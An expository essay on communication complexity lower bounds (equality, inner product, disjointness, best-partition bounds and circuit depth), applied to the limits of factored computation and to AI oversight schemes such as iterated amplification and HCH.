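# Communication complexity lower bounds as a model of the limits of factored computation

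## How a tree of limited workers becomes a communication problem

Factored computation means solving a problem with many workers, each of whom can read and send only a bounded amount of information. A worker may be a person, a call to a language model or an abstract processor. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many bits parties must exchange to compute something about an input when each holds a different part of it. Its theorems bear on factored computation because we can always split the workers into two groups and count the bits that pass between them. If the task requires the groups to exchange a million bits but their messages can carry only a thousand, the workers will fail, however well each group works internally.

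A small example shows both the promise of factored computation and the trouble with it. A ledger has eight pages with at most 1,000 entries on each, and each worker can read only one page. To count the entries, eight workers count one page each and send their totals to four others. Each of the four adds two totals and sends the sum to one of two more workers, who each add two sums and send the result to a final worker. The final worker adds the two results to get the answer. The fan-in, or number of messages one worker combines, is two. The tree depth, or number of levels a message climbs from the workers who read the input to the one who gives the answer, is three. No message carries a number above 4,000, so a message budget of 12 bits is enough.

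Now suppose that pages five to eight are meant to be an exact copy of pages one to four, and the workers have to determine whether the copyist made a mistake. The tree is the same, but the worker at the top now receives one message about the original and one about the copy. Totals aren't enough, because two different ledgers can have the same totals. If the workers use no randomness, each of these two messages has to be as long as the four pages it describes.

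### Why oversight researchers want to split problems

People train AI systems in large part by judging their work, which fails when the work is too big or too hard for a person to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Their proposal, iterated amplification, gives a human expert several copies of the current AI system as assistants. The expert splits a question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The researchers then train the system to reproduce the team's answers and repeat the process with the improved system. A person comparing two designs for a transit network might ask the copies separate questions, such as what construction would cost and which routes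 each design serves badly. If the design documents are too long for the expert to read, the hope is that the expert can keep splitting the question until each piece depends only on isolated facts.

The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding distances in a graph of 64 points, and the system learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers. But a hand-written program split the tasks, and the researchers state that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

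An idealised version involves no training. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This tree is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It yields an answer only if the questions get smaller further down the tree. If every Hugh passed on his question unchanged, the consultations would never end and no one would do any work on the question.

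The non-profit Ought gave the name factored cognition to the general idea of breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. It then asks what would still be out of reach if that person had 100 fast copies of themselves with 15 minutes each, and every copy had 100 more. In a talk, Ought (2018) described a version for real participants. Each works on one question in a separate workspace, where they can take notes, reply, or pose subquestions for somebody else to answer. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. A time limit like this also limits how much workers can communicate, because nobody reads more than a few thousand words in 15 minutes.

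A commenter on the HCH post asked how much such a tree could do with ten levels of people, each with one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, at least if people may pass pointers (short names for large objects) to each other. The commenter replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. Reflection alone seems unlikely to settle the matter, but communication complexity addresses a narrower question with provable answers.

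### Alice, Bob and the cost of a protocol

In *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979), Yao considered two people who each know one whole number and send each other bits to compute a yes-or-no function of the two numbers. His first example is whether the sum of the numbers is odd. This takes one bit, because the first person can tell the second whether the first number is odd, and the second then knows the answer.

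Later writers call the two people Alice and Bob. Alice holds an input x and Bob holds an input y, usually strings of n bits each, and they want to know f(x, y). Both know the function f in advance and have unlimited computing power. Communication complexity counts only the bits they send, not the computation each does alone. Razborov, in *Communication Complexity*, compares their channel to a beam communicator with a spacecraft orbiting Mars.

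The same setting describes two AI agents in a warehouse. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector the warehouse delivered. If they exchange the connector types, they know whether the order is right. If they exchange only the estimates of a match that each made before communicating, they may learn nothing. With two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports 50 per cent whatever it has seen. This is the smallest case of the equality problem, with one bit on each side.

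A protocol is a rule that determines who speaks when and what they send. Alice's first message depends only on x. Bob's reply depends on y and on that message, Alice's next message depends on x and on everything sent so far, and they continue until one of them can name the answer. Each message is a round, and the record of all messages is the transcript. Braverman (2022), in *Communication and information complexity*, represents a protocol as a binary tree, which is separate from the tree of workers. Each branching point is assigned to Alice or Bob and has a rule that computes the next bit from that person's input. Each leaf is labeled with an answer. The depth of the tree is the number of bits in the longest possible conversation.

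The deterministic communication complexity of f, written D(f), is the cost of the best protocol on its worst input:

D(f) is the smallest number of bits that an always-correct protocol can exchange on its worst-case input (x, y).

Authors differ on whether both people must know the answer at the end. The count here follows Yao's example, where it is enough for one of them to know. If the other must know too, the first can send the answer with one more bit.

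D(f) is never more than n, because Alice can always send Bob her whole string. Some functions require far fewer bits. In Razborov's example, Alice and Bob must determine whether x + y is divisible by 2010. Alice needs to send only the remainder of x after division by 2010, which takes 11 bits even if her number has a billion digits.

In a randomised protocol, Alice and Bob may flip coins and may sometimes be wrong. The usual requirement is that they reach the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The randomised communication complexity R(f) is the largest number of bits that the best such protocol ever sends. The exact figure of 2/3 matters little because, as Razborov notes, repeating a protocol 1,000 times and taking the most frequent answer pushes the chance of error below one in ten billion. It matters a little whether the coins are shared or private. Shared coins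 are random bits that both people can read without communicating. With private coins, Alice has to send bits to tell Bob what she flipped.

### Why equality costs n bits

In the equality problem, Alice and Bob want to know whether x and y are the same string, ideally without sending the whole string. This is the copyist's problem from the ledger. A lower bound has to cover every possible protocol. Razborov warns that newcomers tend to begin a proof of impossibility by assuming what a sensible protocol would do, such as compare the first bits at some stage. These arguments fail because a good protocol may do things that look irrelevant until its last step. The generality of lower bounds makes them attractive for studying factored computation, because they also cover decompositions that nobody has thought of yet.

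The proof uses a table with a row for each string Alice might hold and a column for each string Bob might hold. Each cell contains the answer, 1 for equal strings and 0 for different ones. For strings of three bits, it looks like this, with a dot for every 0:

| | y=000 | y=001 | y=010 | y=011 | y=100 | y=101 | y=110 | y=111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x=000 | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
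| x=001 | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| x=010 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · |
| x=011 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · |
| x=100 | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · |
| x=101 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · |
| x=110 | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · |
| x=111 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 |

Suppose two inputs, (x, y) and (x′, y′), lead to the same transcript. Then the mixed input (x, y′) also leads to that transcript. Alice holds x, so she sends the same first message as she did on (x, y). That message is also the first one on (x′, y′), so Bob, who holds y′, replies as he did there. Alice has now seen the same messages as she did on (x, y), so she continues as before, and the same reasoning applies to every later message.

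The inputs that produce any one transcript therefore form a rectangle, which consists of every cell where some set of rows crosses some set of columns. The rows and columns needn't be adjacent. If the last bit of the transcript is the answer, every cell in the rectangle has the same answer, because Alice and Bob send the same bits for all these inputs.

Each of the eight ones on the diagonal needs its own transcript. If the inputs (000, 000) and (101, 101) shared a transcript, for example, the mixed input (000, 101) would share it too, and Alice and Bob would declare two different strings equal. The zeros need at least one more transcript, which makes at least nine. Three bits allow only eight different transcripts, so the conversation takes at least four bits. One of those bits is the announcement, so Alice and Bob must exchange at least three bits before either knows the answer, which is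 as many as Alice would need to send her whole string.

The same argument works for strings of any length n. The diagonal has 2ⁿ ones, so a protocol needs at least 2ⁿ + 1 transcripts and therefore n + 1 bits, or n bits if the answer need not be announced. Two people who want to be certain whether their million-bit files are identical must exchange a million bits in the worst case. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, calls a collection of inputs like this diagonal a fooling set. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of n bits for disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets have no element in common.

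### How fingerprints get around the bound

If Alice and Bob accept a small chance of error and share random bits, they can test whether their strings are equal with very little communication. They read a random n-bit string r from the blackboard. Alice works out whether her string has an odd number of ones in the positions where r has a one, and Bob does the same with his. Alice sends her one-bit result, and Bob checks it against his.

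If the strings are equal, the two results always agree. If the strings differ at some position, then with every other bit of r fixed, changing r's bit at that position from 0 to 1 flips exactly one of the results, because exactly one of the strings has a 1 there. The results therefore agree for one value of that bit and disagree for the other, so Bob catches the difference half the time. For example, if x = 101 and y = 100, the results disagree when r = 011 and agree when r = 110.

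Roughgarden presents the protocol with two independent random strings. Alice sends two bits, and the chance that unequal strings are accepted as equal is one in four. If she sends twenty bits, the chance drops below one in a million. These probabilities don't depend on the length of the strings being compared.

Without shared coins, Alice and Bob need slightly more communication. In the version Razborov describes, they treat their strings as the coefficients of two polynomials and agree beforehand on a prime number p between 3n and 6n. Alice picks a random whole number below p, evaluates her polynomial there, and sends Bob the number and the result's remainder after division by p. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than n of the p points, so Bob misses a difference at most a third of the time. For million-bit strings, Alice sends two numbers of at most 23 bits each.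 Roughgarden also proves Newman's theorem, a general result that giving up shared coins never adds more than about log n bits. In practice, as he remarks, a hash function published in advance can often replace the coins, though this is safe only if nobody chooses the files with that function in mind.

Shared coins help unusually much with equality. Disjointness and inner product mod 2 (whether the number of positions where both strings have a one is odd) require communication proportional to n even with shared coins.

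### From the tree to Alice and Bob

A standard argument in the theory of distributed computing extends results about two people to a whole network. *Quadratic and Near-Quadratic Lower Bounds for the CONGEST Model* (Censor-Hillel, Khoury and Paz, 2017) uses it for networks of computers that send short messages along their links in each round. For a tree of workers, or any other arrangement, the argument goes as follows.

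1. Draw a cut, that is, divide the workers into two groups. Call the part of the input that the first group reads x and the part that the second group reads y. No worker may read from both.
2. Give x to Alice and y to Bob. Both also know the instructions that every worker follows.
3. Alice plays all the workers in the first group and Bob plays all those in the second. Messages inside a group cost nothing, because one person is playing both the sender and the receiver.
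4. Whenever a worker in one group sends a message to a worker in the other, the person playing the sender passes it to the other person. This costs at most b bits, where b is the message budget.
5. When the top worker produces the answer, the person playing that worker knows f(x, y).

Alice and Bob have now computed f. If at most m messages crossed the cut, they spent at most m × b bits. No correct protocol can spend fewer than D(f) bits in the worst case, so

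m × b ≥ D(f).

If the workers flip coins and make occasional errors, R(f) takes the place of D(f).

In a tree like HCH, questions travel down and answers travel up, and m includes both. The inequality also relies on the pattern of messages being independent of the input. If a worker can choose to stay silent, or to send three bits where it might have sent five, then the silence and the length also carry information, and the count has to include it.

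Suppose the ledger's four original pages hold 80,000 bits of text in total. A cut just below the top of the tree separates the workers who read the original from everyone else. Only one message crosses this cut, so m = 1, and a tree that always detects a copying error needs a message budget of at least 80,000 bits. If the two sides can exchange messages of 1,000 bits, they need at least 80 of them. With shared coins, a 20-bit fingerprint is enough. The workers lower down can build it together, since each can compute the odd-or-even result for one page and the next can combine them. The difficulty disappears if the input partition changes so that a single worker sees line one of the original next to line one of the copy, because each reader can then report "match" or "mismatch" in one bit.

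The inequality holds for every cut, and the hard part is finding one where the two sides hold a lot of relevant input but few messages cross. Censor-Hillel and colleagues found such a cut for the minimum vertex cover problem, which asks for a smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network. In their networks of n computers, Alice's and Bob's inputs are about n² bits long, while only about log n links join the two sides and each link carries about log n bits per round. Any exact method therefore takes at least on the order of n²/log² n rounds. Earlier constructions had many more links crossing the cut for inputs of the same size, so they gave much weaker bounds.

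A low D(f) across some cut is no evidence that a problem is easy to split. Yao's odd-or-even example needs only one bit of communication, but computing the parity of a long string still takes several levels of workers when each can combine only a few messages. Censor-Hillel and colleagues also prove that for exact shortest paths between all pairs of points in a weighted network, the Alice-and-Bob argument cannot give a lower bound that grows faster than n, whatever function and network are chosen. They left open whether the problem's true complexity grows faster than that.

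### What the model assumes

How well the inequality applies to a real group of workers depends on how closely the group fits the two-party model. A slide in Umans's lecture *Communication Complexity* lists most of the model's assumptions, which are restated below in terms of workers.

- Somebody fixes the input partition before the work starts. A bound for one partition may vanish under another, as it does when the ledger and its copy lie side by side.
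- Only one side sees each part of the input. If a worker on Alice's side can open one of Bob's pages, Alice can no longer play that worker from what she holds, and the argument stops at step 3 unless the count includes what the worker reads.
- The workers know the problem and their instructions beforehand, and the instructions don't depend on the input. A manager who reads the whole ledger and then writes tailored instructions is sending messages, and the count should include them.
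- The bound concerns the worst inputs. Of the 64 pairs of three-bit strings, 56 are unequal, so two people who always answer "different" are right seven times in eight on random pairs without exchanging a bit. Braverman describes a partial remedy, also due to Yao: for every function there is some probability distribution over inputs on which a protocol with a given average error costs as much as R(f) for that error. But the distribution that makes a function hard may look nothing like the cases that real workers meet.
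- The workers have unlimited ability, and their thinking, memory and time cost nothing. For a lower bound this is harmless, since people and language models who forget things or run out of time can't get by with fewer bits than perfect reasoners. It does matter for protocols that save communication, because a short message may take more work to write or to decode than a real worker can manage. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, therefore keep separate accounts for language-model agents: they hold fixed what the model can do in one call, and charge for the calls, the context and the traffic between context and memory.

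## The view that some tasks force large messages

Some problems can be split among workers who send only short messages, even though the answer depends on every part of the input. Parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of ones, is an example. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so the workers must read every position. But a worker who has read a fragment needs to report only whether it held an odd number of ones, and a worker who receives several such reports can merge them into one bit of the same kind. Parity takes several levels of workers if the fan-in is small, but no message is longer than one bit. Majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are ones, also needs only short messages. Alice can count the ones in her half and send Bob the total, as de Wolf notes in *A Brief Introduction to Communication Complexity* (2012). If her half has a million bits,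 the total fits in 20 bits.

Inner product mod 2 looks like a small variation on parity, since the task is to determine whether Alice's x and Bob's y both have a one at an odd number of positions. If x = 1101 and y = 1011, both have a one in only the first and last positions, so the count is two and the answer is "even".

Here Alice can't summarise her string, because Bob's string determines which of her ones count. If Bob's only one is at position 700, the answer is Alice's bit 700. If he has ones at positions 3 and 9, the answer is the parity of her bits there. In general, the answer is the parity of Alice's bits at the positions where Bob has ones, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets of positions. The case for treating communication bounds as limits on factored computation rests on problems like this, where a fragment has no short summary that serves every purpose.

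That is only an intuition, though. Bob can talk too, and perhaps a clever exchange of hints would save most of the bits.

### Why inner product needs about n bits

As with equality, the proof starts from a table of all inputs. Write +1 where the count is even and −1 where it is odd. For strings of two bits, the table is:

| | y=00 | y=01 | y=10 | y=11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x=00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
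| x=01 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| x=10 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| x=11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two different rows agree in exactly half of the columns, for the same reason that a one-bit fingerprint misses a difference half the time. So if we multiply the two rows cell by cell and add the products, we get zero.

The inputs that lead to one transcript form a rectangle, and Alice and Bob give the same answer on all of it. They do well only if their rectangles are lopsided, with many more +1s than −1s or the reverse. Lindsey's lemma limits how lopsided a rectangle can be. If it has r rows and s columns, the sum of its entries has absolute value at most √(r · s · 2ⁿ).

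1. Add the r rows together, column by column. This gives 2ⁿ column totals, one for each string Bob might hold.
2. Square the column totals and add the squares. When we multiply out, each row paired with itself contributes 2ⁿ and each pair of different rows contributes zero. The squares therefore add up to r · 2ⁿ.
3. The sum over the rectangle is the sum of s of these column totals. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of s numbers is at most s times the sum of their squares, which here is at most s · r · 2ⁿ. Taking the square root gives the lemma.

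The lemma gives a bound for protocols that never err. Their rectangles contain only +1s or only −1s, so the entries of an r × s rectangle add up to r · s or −r · s. By the lemma, r · s is at most √(r · s · 2ⁿ), so r · s is at most 2ⁿ. In the small table, for example, no uniform rectangle has more than four cells. The full table has 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ cells, so Alice and Bob need at least 2ⁿ rectangles and therefore at least n bits, counting the announcement of the answer. Sending all of x and announcing the answer takes n + 1 bits, at most one more than the minimum.

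For equality, coin flips and a small chance of error cut the communication from a million bits to about twenty, but they don't help here. Suppose a randomised protocol is right with probability 2/3 on every input. Then it is also right 2/3 of the time on random inputs, so some outcome of the coin flips makes it right on at least 2/3 of the table. With that outcome fixed, the protocol is deterministic again and divides the table into rectangles. Its right cells outnumber its wrong ones by at least a third of the table. But it gives only one answer within each rectangle, so right cells can outnumber wrong ones there by at most the difference between the number of +1s and the number of −1s.

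The discrepancy of a function is the largest imbalance in any rectangle, as a share of the whole table. By Lindsey's lemma, the discrepancy of inner product is at most 2^(−n/2). A protocol whose correct answers exceed its wrong ones by one third of the table therefore needs at least 2^(n/2)/3 rectangles, and so at least n/2 − log₂ 3 bits, which is the bound de Wolf gives.

A slightly more careful count almost doubles the bound. The calculation above treats each rectangle as if it were as large as the whole table, although together the rectangles fill the table only once. If there are N rectangles, applying Cauchy–Schwarz to their actual sizes shows that their imbalances add up to at most √(N/2ⁿ). This sum must be at least 1/3, so N is at least 2ⁿ/9 and the protocol needs at least n − 3.2 bits. Allowing Alice and Bob to be wrong a third of the time therefore saves them at most four bits. Braverman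 notes that discrepancy bounds stay high even for protocols that barely beat guessing. By the same calculation, a protocol that is right on only 51 per cent of random inputs saves at most twelve bits.

Chor and Goldreich gave the first proof that inner product has small discrepancy, according to *Monotone Complexity of Spanning Tree Polynomial Re-visited* (2021). Their paper, *Unbiased Bits from Sources of Weak Randomness and Probabilistic Communication Complexity* (1986), also studied how to extract fair coin flips from poor sources of randomness. In it, they proved that most functions need communication proportional to n, even with randomness. This result is weak evidence about any particular task, because a typical function is an arbitrary table of answers with no pattern, and nobody would ask a team of workers to compute one.

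Suppose x and y have a million bits each, and each message can hold at most 100 bits. Then at least 10,000 messages must cross the cut between the workers who read x and those who read y. If only one message crosses, as in a tree where one branch reads x and reports once, that message must be about a million bits long. A million bits is 125,000 characters of plain text, far more than one of Ought's participants could read in 15 minutes.

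### Disjointness, where coins help only a little

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a calendar with their own free hours marked, and they want to know whether they are both free at any of n hours. This is the disjointness problem. Like equality, it has a fooling set, whose members must all have different transcripts.

For each of Alice's 2ⁿ possible calendars, there is one case in which Bob is free at exactly the hours when she is busy. In all of these cases, the right answer is that no common hour exists. Suppose two of them lead to the same transcript. Alice's calendars in the two cases differ at some hour, say Tuesday at ten, when she is free in the first case and busy in the second. Bob is therefore free at that hour in the second case. If we combine Alice's calendar from the first case with Bob's from the second, both are free on Tuesday at ten. This mixed case lies in the same rectangle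 and leads to the same transcript, so Alice and Bob wrongly conclude that they can't meet.

The 2ⁿ cases therefore need 2ⁿ transcripts, and overlapping calendars need at least one more, so the protocol needs at least n + 1 bits, including the announcement. Leach (2026), in *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games*, gives n + 1 as the exact number required.

The randomised bound is much harder to prove. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger first showed that disjointness needs a number of bits proportional to n even if Alice and Bob may err, and Razborov soon found a simpler proof. Discrepancy is too weak to prove this bound. For each hour, the cases in which both are free at that hour form a rectangle, and these n rectangles cover every overlapping case. (For the same reason, a single shared hour is enough to prove an overlap.) However we weight the inputs, either one answer has noticeably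 more weight than the other across the whole table, or one of the n rectangles, in which every input has the same answer, has a noticeable share of the weight. De Wolf puts the smallest possible discrepancy at 1/(2n + 1), which yields a bound of only about log n bits.

Razborov's proof uses inputs that are hard to tell apart. Chattopadhyay and Pitassi (2010) describe them for general n in *The Story of Set Disjointness*, but seven hours are enough to show the pattern. A referee secretly sets one hour aside at random and divides the other six equally between Alice and Bob. Each then has four candidate hours, their own three and the one set aside, and the referee marks two of the four as free. Their free hours can overlap only at the hour set aside, which is free for both a quarter of the time. Alice sees her two free hours but doesn't know whether either is the one set aside.

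When there are many hours, a short conversation leaves a large family of calendars that Alice might still hold. If more than a fifth of her candidate hours were each free in less than a quarter of these calendars, the calendars would vary too little for the family to be so large. So most hours are free in a fair share of the calendars still possible for Alice, and the same is true of Bob's. Any transcript that fits many disjoint pairs therefore also fits a comparable number of pairs that overlap at exactly one hour. Alice and Bob give the same answer for all these pairs, so they are wrong too often. They can avoid this only by talking until the families are very small, which takes a number of bits proportional to n.

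The bound depends on the referee choosing calendars that are correlated. If the calendars are independent, the number of bits needed falls to roughly √n. Hunter, Milojević and colleagues (2026) give a short proof for this case in *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions*.

Bar-Yossef and colleagues later found a proof based on how much information the conversation reveals about the calendars. Disjointness consists of n small questions, each asking whether both people are free at one hour. If the conversation looked the same whether only Alice or only Bob was free at a given hour, then by the mixing argument it would also look the same whether both were free or both were busy, and the answer would sometimes be wrong. So Alice and Bob must reveal some fixed amount of information about each hour, and when the hours are independent, these amounts add up to a total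 proportional to n.

Information adds up across tasks, but bits of communication don't always. *Communication complexity* (UNSW Sydney, 2025) describes a proof by Mackenzie and Saffidine that two sides can sometimes communicate fewer bits by handling several tasks together. A manager who has a lower bound for one question therefore can't multiply it by the number of questions to get a bound for all of them.

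### Many workers who each hold a private part

The communication a team needs can grow with the number of workers as well as the length of the input. Suppose k workers each have a calendar of n hours and want to know whether there is an hour when everyone is free. If each sends a full calendar to a coordinator, the total is n · k bits. *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) proves that no method can reduce this total by more than a constant factor, even if the method is allowed a small chance of error, provided that k is at least of the order of log n. This bound is for private messages between the coordinator and the workers, and the paper derives a corresponding bound for teams in which any worker may write to any other.

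The coordinator could take a shortcut by going through the hours one at a time and asking the workers in turn until it finds one who is busy. When many workers are busy, this takes only a question or two per hour. The hard inputs therefore include many hours when exactly one randomly chosen worker is busy, so the coordinator has to ask about half the team on average. At other hours, each worker is free or busy with equal probability, which makes the calendars too varied for the workers to compress into a short summary.

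No single cut accounts for all of this communication. If we divide the team into two groups, the workers in one group can merge their calendars into a single calendar of n hours, which takes about n bits to send across. The Alice-and-Bob inequality, m × b ≥ D(f), therefore never gives more than about n bits for this problem, although the team's total is of the order of n · k. The gap can be even wider for other functions. *Partition Arguments in Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2009) gives a function of three inputs that needs of the order of n bits with randomness, while the best bound from any cut is of the order of log n. A weak bound across every cut therefore doesn't show that a little communication is enough for the team.

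If every message goes on a board that the whole team can read, instead of being sent privately, the bound for disjointness falls to the order of n log k, which *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) derives in a new way. For a thousand workers, log k is about 10, so leaving constant factors aside, the team writes a hundredth as much as it would with private messages, because once somebody reports being busy at noon on Monday, nobody else needs to mention that hour. But a worker who has to follow everything on the board reads of the order of n log k bits, which is more than a full calendar, and the workers in factored computation are limited in what they can read.

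Cutting long messages into short ones doesn't reduce the total communication either. *When Distributed Computation is Communication Expensive* (2013) gives lower bounds for data spread over many sites, and these hold even if every message is a single bit and every site has unlimited memory and computing power.

### Matching pairs make inner product easy

The bound for inner product assumes that one side holds x and the other holds y. If each worker instead reads the same positions of both strings, it can count the positions where both have a one and report whether that count is odd. The rest of the tree then computes the parity of these reports. This reduces the communication needed across the cut from 10,000 messages of 100 bits to one bit.

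Disjointness becomes just as easy, since each worker can report in one bit whether the two sets overlap in that worker's part. Radhakrishnan, Harsha and Mukhopadhyay (2011), in *Applications to VLSI design and time-space tradeoffs*, observe that equality, disjointness and inner product all need only a constant number of bits under the right division of the input. To show that a task itself forces large messages, one therefore has to show that every reasonable division requires them.

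Chip designers faced this question early, because they can choose where on a chip each input arrives. In *A Complexity Theory for VLSI*, Thompson (1980) modelled a chip as a flat rectangle of wires and transistors, in which each wire carries one bit per time step. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the general form of the argument. A chip of area A is at most √A wide on its shorter side. Sweep a line along the chip until half of the inputs lie on each side of it. The line may need a small jog to make the halves exactly equal, but only about √A wires can cross it. In T time steps, these wires carry about T · √A bits, so

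T · √A must be at least of the order of D_best(f).

Here D_best(f) is the best-partition communication complexity of f: the smallest D(f) over all ways of giving half of the input bits to Alice and the other half to Bob. The halves must be equal, or at least comparable, because otherwise Alice could take the whole input and no communication would be needed. Alice and Bob may choose the division to suit the function, but they must choose it before they see the input. *Communication complexity* (Papadimitriou and Sipser, 1984) studied this measure in its own right.

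Thompson found that when a chip sorts N numbers or computes their Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, its area times the square of its running time must be at least on the order of N² log² N. A chip that works twice as fast therefore needs about four times the area, wherever the designer puts the inputs. He also designed chips that come close to this limit, so the bound reflects the area and time that moving the data actually requires.

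### A problem that is hard under every even split

For yes-or-no questions, Radhakrishnan and colleagues use shifted equality. The input is two n-bit strings, x and y, and a number i, and the question is whether x equals y after a rotation by i places. For example, 0011 and 1001 match after a rotation by one place.

For ordinary equality, a manager can place each bit of x next to the bit of y that it has to match. With a shift, the matching bit depends on i, which the manager doesn't know when dividing the input. However the manager divides it, one side holds at least a third of x and the other holds at least a third of y. That gives at least n/3 × n/3 = n²/9 pairs with a bit of x on one side and a bit of y on the other. Each pair lines up under exactly one of the n possible shifts, so an average shift lines up at least n/9 pairs across the division. If we fix a shift that lines up at least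 that many and set all the other bits to zero, the two sides have to solve ordinary equality on strings of at least n/9 bits, so they must exchange about that many bits.

Workers who tolerate a small risk of error can get around this bound. They share the value of i, which takes about log n bits, and compare fingerprints of the parts that line up across the cut. But the counting argument also works with inner product in place of equality. Shifted inner product is the problem of deciding whether x and the rotated y both have a one at an odd number of positions. Positions set to zero add nothing to the count, so the workers must still compute inner product on at least n/9 pairs, and randomness saves almost no communication on that problem. Shifted inner product therefore needs long messages under every even split, even when the workers tolerate a small risk of error.

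The bound also applies to a tree of workers in which only the workers at the bottom read the input, each reads a small part that no other worker reads, and every worker above them combines two messages. A path that starts at the top and always follows the branch that reads more of the input eventually reaches a branch that reads at most two-thirds of it. The first such branch reads at least a third, because it is the larger part of a branch that reads more than two-thirds. Only one link connects it to the rest of the tree.

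The counting argument still holds for a split this uneven. For large n, at least n/9 pairs line up across the link under some shift. With strings of a million bits, the link must carry about 111,000 bits, or more than 1,100 messages of 100 bits. If each worker reports only once, some worker must send a report of about 111,000 bits, no matter how the manager assigns the pages.

The bound depends on fixing the division in advance. A manager who read i first could assign matching positions to the same workers, and the problem would again need only one-bit messages. For some problems, though, even having many divisions available doesn't help much. *On Multi-Partition Communication Complexity of Triangle-Freeness* (2001) builds on a lemma of Papadimitriou and Sipser about networks whose links are divided evenly between two sides. It shows that recognising that a network contains no triangle (three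 points all linked to one another) stays hard even for protocols that can use exponentially many different divisions of the links.

### How many behaviours can one fragment call for?

Most real tasks have no theorem of their own, but a reader can apply the reasoning behind these bounds by hand. The first step is to list everything that one worker's fragment might contain. Two possible contents belong in the same group if the right answer is the same for both, whatever the other fragments contain. Each group requires different behaviour from the rest of the system. If the worker sends one message and the system must always be right, each group needs its own message, so with N groups the message needs at least log N bits.

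A fragment of a parity problem can require either of two behaviours, so one bit is enough. For majority, a fragment of n bits can require up to n + 1 behaviours, one for each possible number of 1s. For inner product, with x as the fragment, all 2ⁿ strings require different behaviours. Two strings that differ at position 700, for example, need different answers when y has a 1 only at that position. The message therefore needs n bits. Equality also has 2ⁿ behaviours, yet a fingerprint of 20 bits is nearly always enough, so if the task allows occasional errors, a high count suggests that a large message may be needed but does not prove it.

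Suppose a worker reads the chapter of a contract that defines its terms. If the other workers need to know only whether the chapter limits liability, there are two ways they might have to behave, and one bit is enough to tell them which. But if the chapter defines 40 terms, each of which may or may not cover subsidiary companies, and a clause elsewhere could depend on any one of them, there are 2⁴⁰ ways. A single message that prepares the other workers for every such clause needs 40 bits. If the worker who reads the clause can ask about the term it depends on, six bits are enough to name the term and one bit is enough to answer.

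## The view that some tasks force deep trees or many rounds

Parity needs only one-bit messages, but the messages still have to climb. If each worker combines at most f messages, a worker one level above the readers can know about at most f pieces of the input, a worker two levels up about f² pieces, and a worker d levels up about f^d. An answer that depends on all N pieces therefore needs f^d ≥ N, or

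d ≥ log_f N.

With a million pieces and a fan-in of ten, the tree has at least six levels above the readers. A fan-in of 100 lowers this minimum to three, and a fan-in of two raises it to 20. Longer messages don't reduce the depth, because a worker can't pass on anything about pieces that nobody below it has read.

Six levels don't take long: if the readers and every worker above them take 15 minutes each, as in Ought's proposal, the answer arrives after an hour and three-quarters. The HCH tree that Christiano's commenter asked about, with ten levels and ten queries per person, could draw on ten billion pieces. An argument that depth seriously limits factored computation needs tasks that take many more levels than this, or workers who can't do much with what they receive.

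### Workers who can report only "all" or "any"

A manager who receives thousands of reports may only have time to check something simple, such as whether all of them are "yes" or whether any is. Circuits made of AND and OR gates model a team of such managers. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. The gates may have any number of inputs, and the circuit may use the negation of any input bit. The team needs only one level to check whether every page of a contract has a signature, however many pages there are.

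Parity is much harder for a shallow circuit. Suppose the circuit has two levels, with one OR gate on top of many ANDs, and should output 1 for odd strings. If an AND outputs 1 for an odd string but ignores some bit, it also outputs 1 when that bit flips and the string becomes even, which makes the circuit wrong. Each useful AND must therefore read all n bits, so it outputs 1 for only one string. There are 2^(n−1) odd strings, so the circuit needs 2^(n−1) ANDs, which is 524,288 for 20 bits.

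Adding levels reduces the number of gates needed. If we split the string into √n groups of √n bits, a circuit with three levels can compute parity with about 2^√n gates. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit with d levels needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute parity, where c is a fixed constant, so no design does much better. For a million bits, the exponent is 1,000c with three levels, 100c with four and 10c with seven. Parity therefore lies outside AC⁰, the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels and at most a fixed power of n gates.

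The proof rests on Håstad's switching lemma. The intuition is that fixing some input bits at random can greatly simplify a shallow circuit while leaving parity as hard as before. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls reading the manuscript in 1985 as a new graduate student. He had checked every step but could not explain the intuition to his adviser.

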